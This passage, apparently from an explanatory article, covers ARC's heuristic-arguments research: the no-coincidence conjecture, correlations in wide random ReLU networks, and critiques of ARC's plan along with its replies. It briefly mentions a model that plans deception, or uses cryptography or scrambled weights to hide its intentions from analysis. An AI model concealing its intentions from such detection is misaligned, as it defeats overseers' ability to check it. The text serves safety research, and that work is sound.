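The advice could be a proof, but V would then have to reject every circuit without the property. Short proofs for all the circuits that have it would probably require NP = coNP, which is unlikely. The conjecture is weaker because V may accept some circuits that lack the property, provided they are rare. The advice could, for example, point out a structure that makes the property plausible without proving it.

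Random circuits are a natural starting point because they are supposed to behave like random functions. In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025), Dunbar and Aaronson study when random neural networks do the same. Using an approximation for very wide networks, they find that different inputs give nearly independent outputs exactly when the neurons' activation function is nonlinear and averages zero over normally distributed inputs.

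ReLU fails this test because its average output is 0.40. Every neuron's output is zero or positive, so even two inputs with nothing in common produce states that partly point in the same direction. In a wide random network, the cosine of the angle between these states is 0.32 after one layer, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three. An estimator that treated a deep ReLU network as a random function would therefore be wrong from the first layer, even though the weights are random. Subtracting 0.40 from every neuron's output would remove this alignment.

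Dunbar and Aaronson propose a version of the conjecture for neural networks, with the same two conditions on V. They take no position on whether it's true. They also point out that the outputs of a network of width *n* still depend on each other by about 1/*n*, so making the dependence exponentially small may take an exponentially wide network.

Even if the conjecture is true, it is of limited help to ARC's plan. It applies to astronomically large coincidences, but an estimate of a catastrophe's probability would be dangerous if it were even a hundred times too low. It also implies only that the advice exists. Most cryptographers believe that one can scramble any program so that its code reveals nothing useful beyond what the program does. If someone scrambled a network's weights in this way, there might be a short reason for its behaviour that no feasible analysis could recover. ARC therefore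 wants to watch training and record each piece of structure as it appears.

### Can one framework hold both logic and statistics?

A mathematician who spent about three months at ARC came away thinking that heuristic arguments combine logic, which concerns what follows from what, with statistics, which concerns what happens on average, and that the two shouldn't be combined. Statistical reasoning gives good guesses about prime numbers, but that alone doesn't imply that proofs and probabilities share a common theory. Saying that two quantities are independent is also a mathematical claim, which one would have to prove in each case.

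The no-coincidence conjecture later led him to withdraw the blanket version of this criticism. Suppose a circuit always outputs zero. Part of the reason might be a component that outputs zero as long as a certain theorem is true, and explaining that component requires the theorem. Another component might scramble its input into 100 bits and output one only if all of them are zero. The explanation for why it outputs zero on any given input is that the probability of all 100 bits being zero is only 2⁻¹⁰⁰. A full explanation of the circuit has to combine both kinds of reasoning into one estimate.

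He still expects limits, because some true statements have no proof in a given system of axioms and cryptography hides some reasons. He therefore doubts that heuristic arguments will help much against a model that uses cryptography to hide its intentions. He would prefer ARC to spend less effort on fully general principles and more on learning about particular systems. The results on wide random networks are closer to this, since they rely on a detailed analysis of one kind of network.

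### What an explanation has to cover

The former ARC researcher mainly doubted whether explanations could be found for large models. ARC planned to search for them automatically, by minimising a score for how much remained unexplained. But some of a model's behaviour has no explanation inside the model. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because the training texts do, and the reasons for that lie in American politics. The search has to treat such regularities as given. If it treats too many this way, it might include "the model behaves well when asked to", and the explanation would be useless for safety.

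If it accepts too few, it wastes its effort. A model may have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without having learned that gravity explains both. A search that gets credit for connecting facts could use all its resources rediscovering Newton's theory before it reaches the part of the model that plans a deception. He called this the problem of capacity allocation and said ARC had no solution to it.

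In a 2026 reply, someone at ARC said the plan had changed and no longer needed one. ARC had earlier imagined a single estimator that gives its best guess from whatever arguments it receives, but it now imagines a series of estimators, each with a larger computing budget than the last. The explanation has about as many parameters as the network and is meant to cover the structure that training has built into the network as a whole, rather than to answer particular questions. It leaves out details without structure, because an estimator with a larger budget can work them out when a question depends on them.

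The reply also clarified which facts need an explanation. ARC used to think that it might have to accept some logical facts as given, such as the value of a queen in chess. It now wants to explain everything that happens inside a purely computational system. If losing its queen makes a chess program 96.2% less likely to beat a certain opponent, the estimator should be able to deduce that figure more accurately than one could estimate it by playing games. Only facts about the outside world, such as which words people use together, would still have to come from data.

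This removes the need to decide which parts of a computation are worth explaining, but it makes the goal more ambitious, as the reply acknowledged, because the explanation now has to account for all of a model's learned structure. The allocation question also returns for facts about the world, where ARC wants to record roughly what the model has learned. The reply expressed confidence that this will work, but ARC has postponed most research on this part of the problem until it can explain networks in purely computational settings.

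The 2026 post by ARC's researcher proposes to handle real-world data by learning the distribution of inputs from samples and then deducing the network's behaviour on that distribution. Suppose the inputs are single numbers from a normal distribution with a known variance of 1 and an unknown mean, which happens to be zero, and we want to know how often they exceed 2. We could count the cases in a sample, or use the sample to estimate the mean and calculate the answer from that. The second method has a squared error about 7.6 times smaller. But the gain comes from assuming a normal distribution. If large values are more common than in a normal distribution, the calculated probability will be too low, however many samples we use to estimate the mean.
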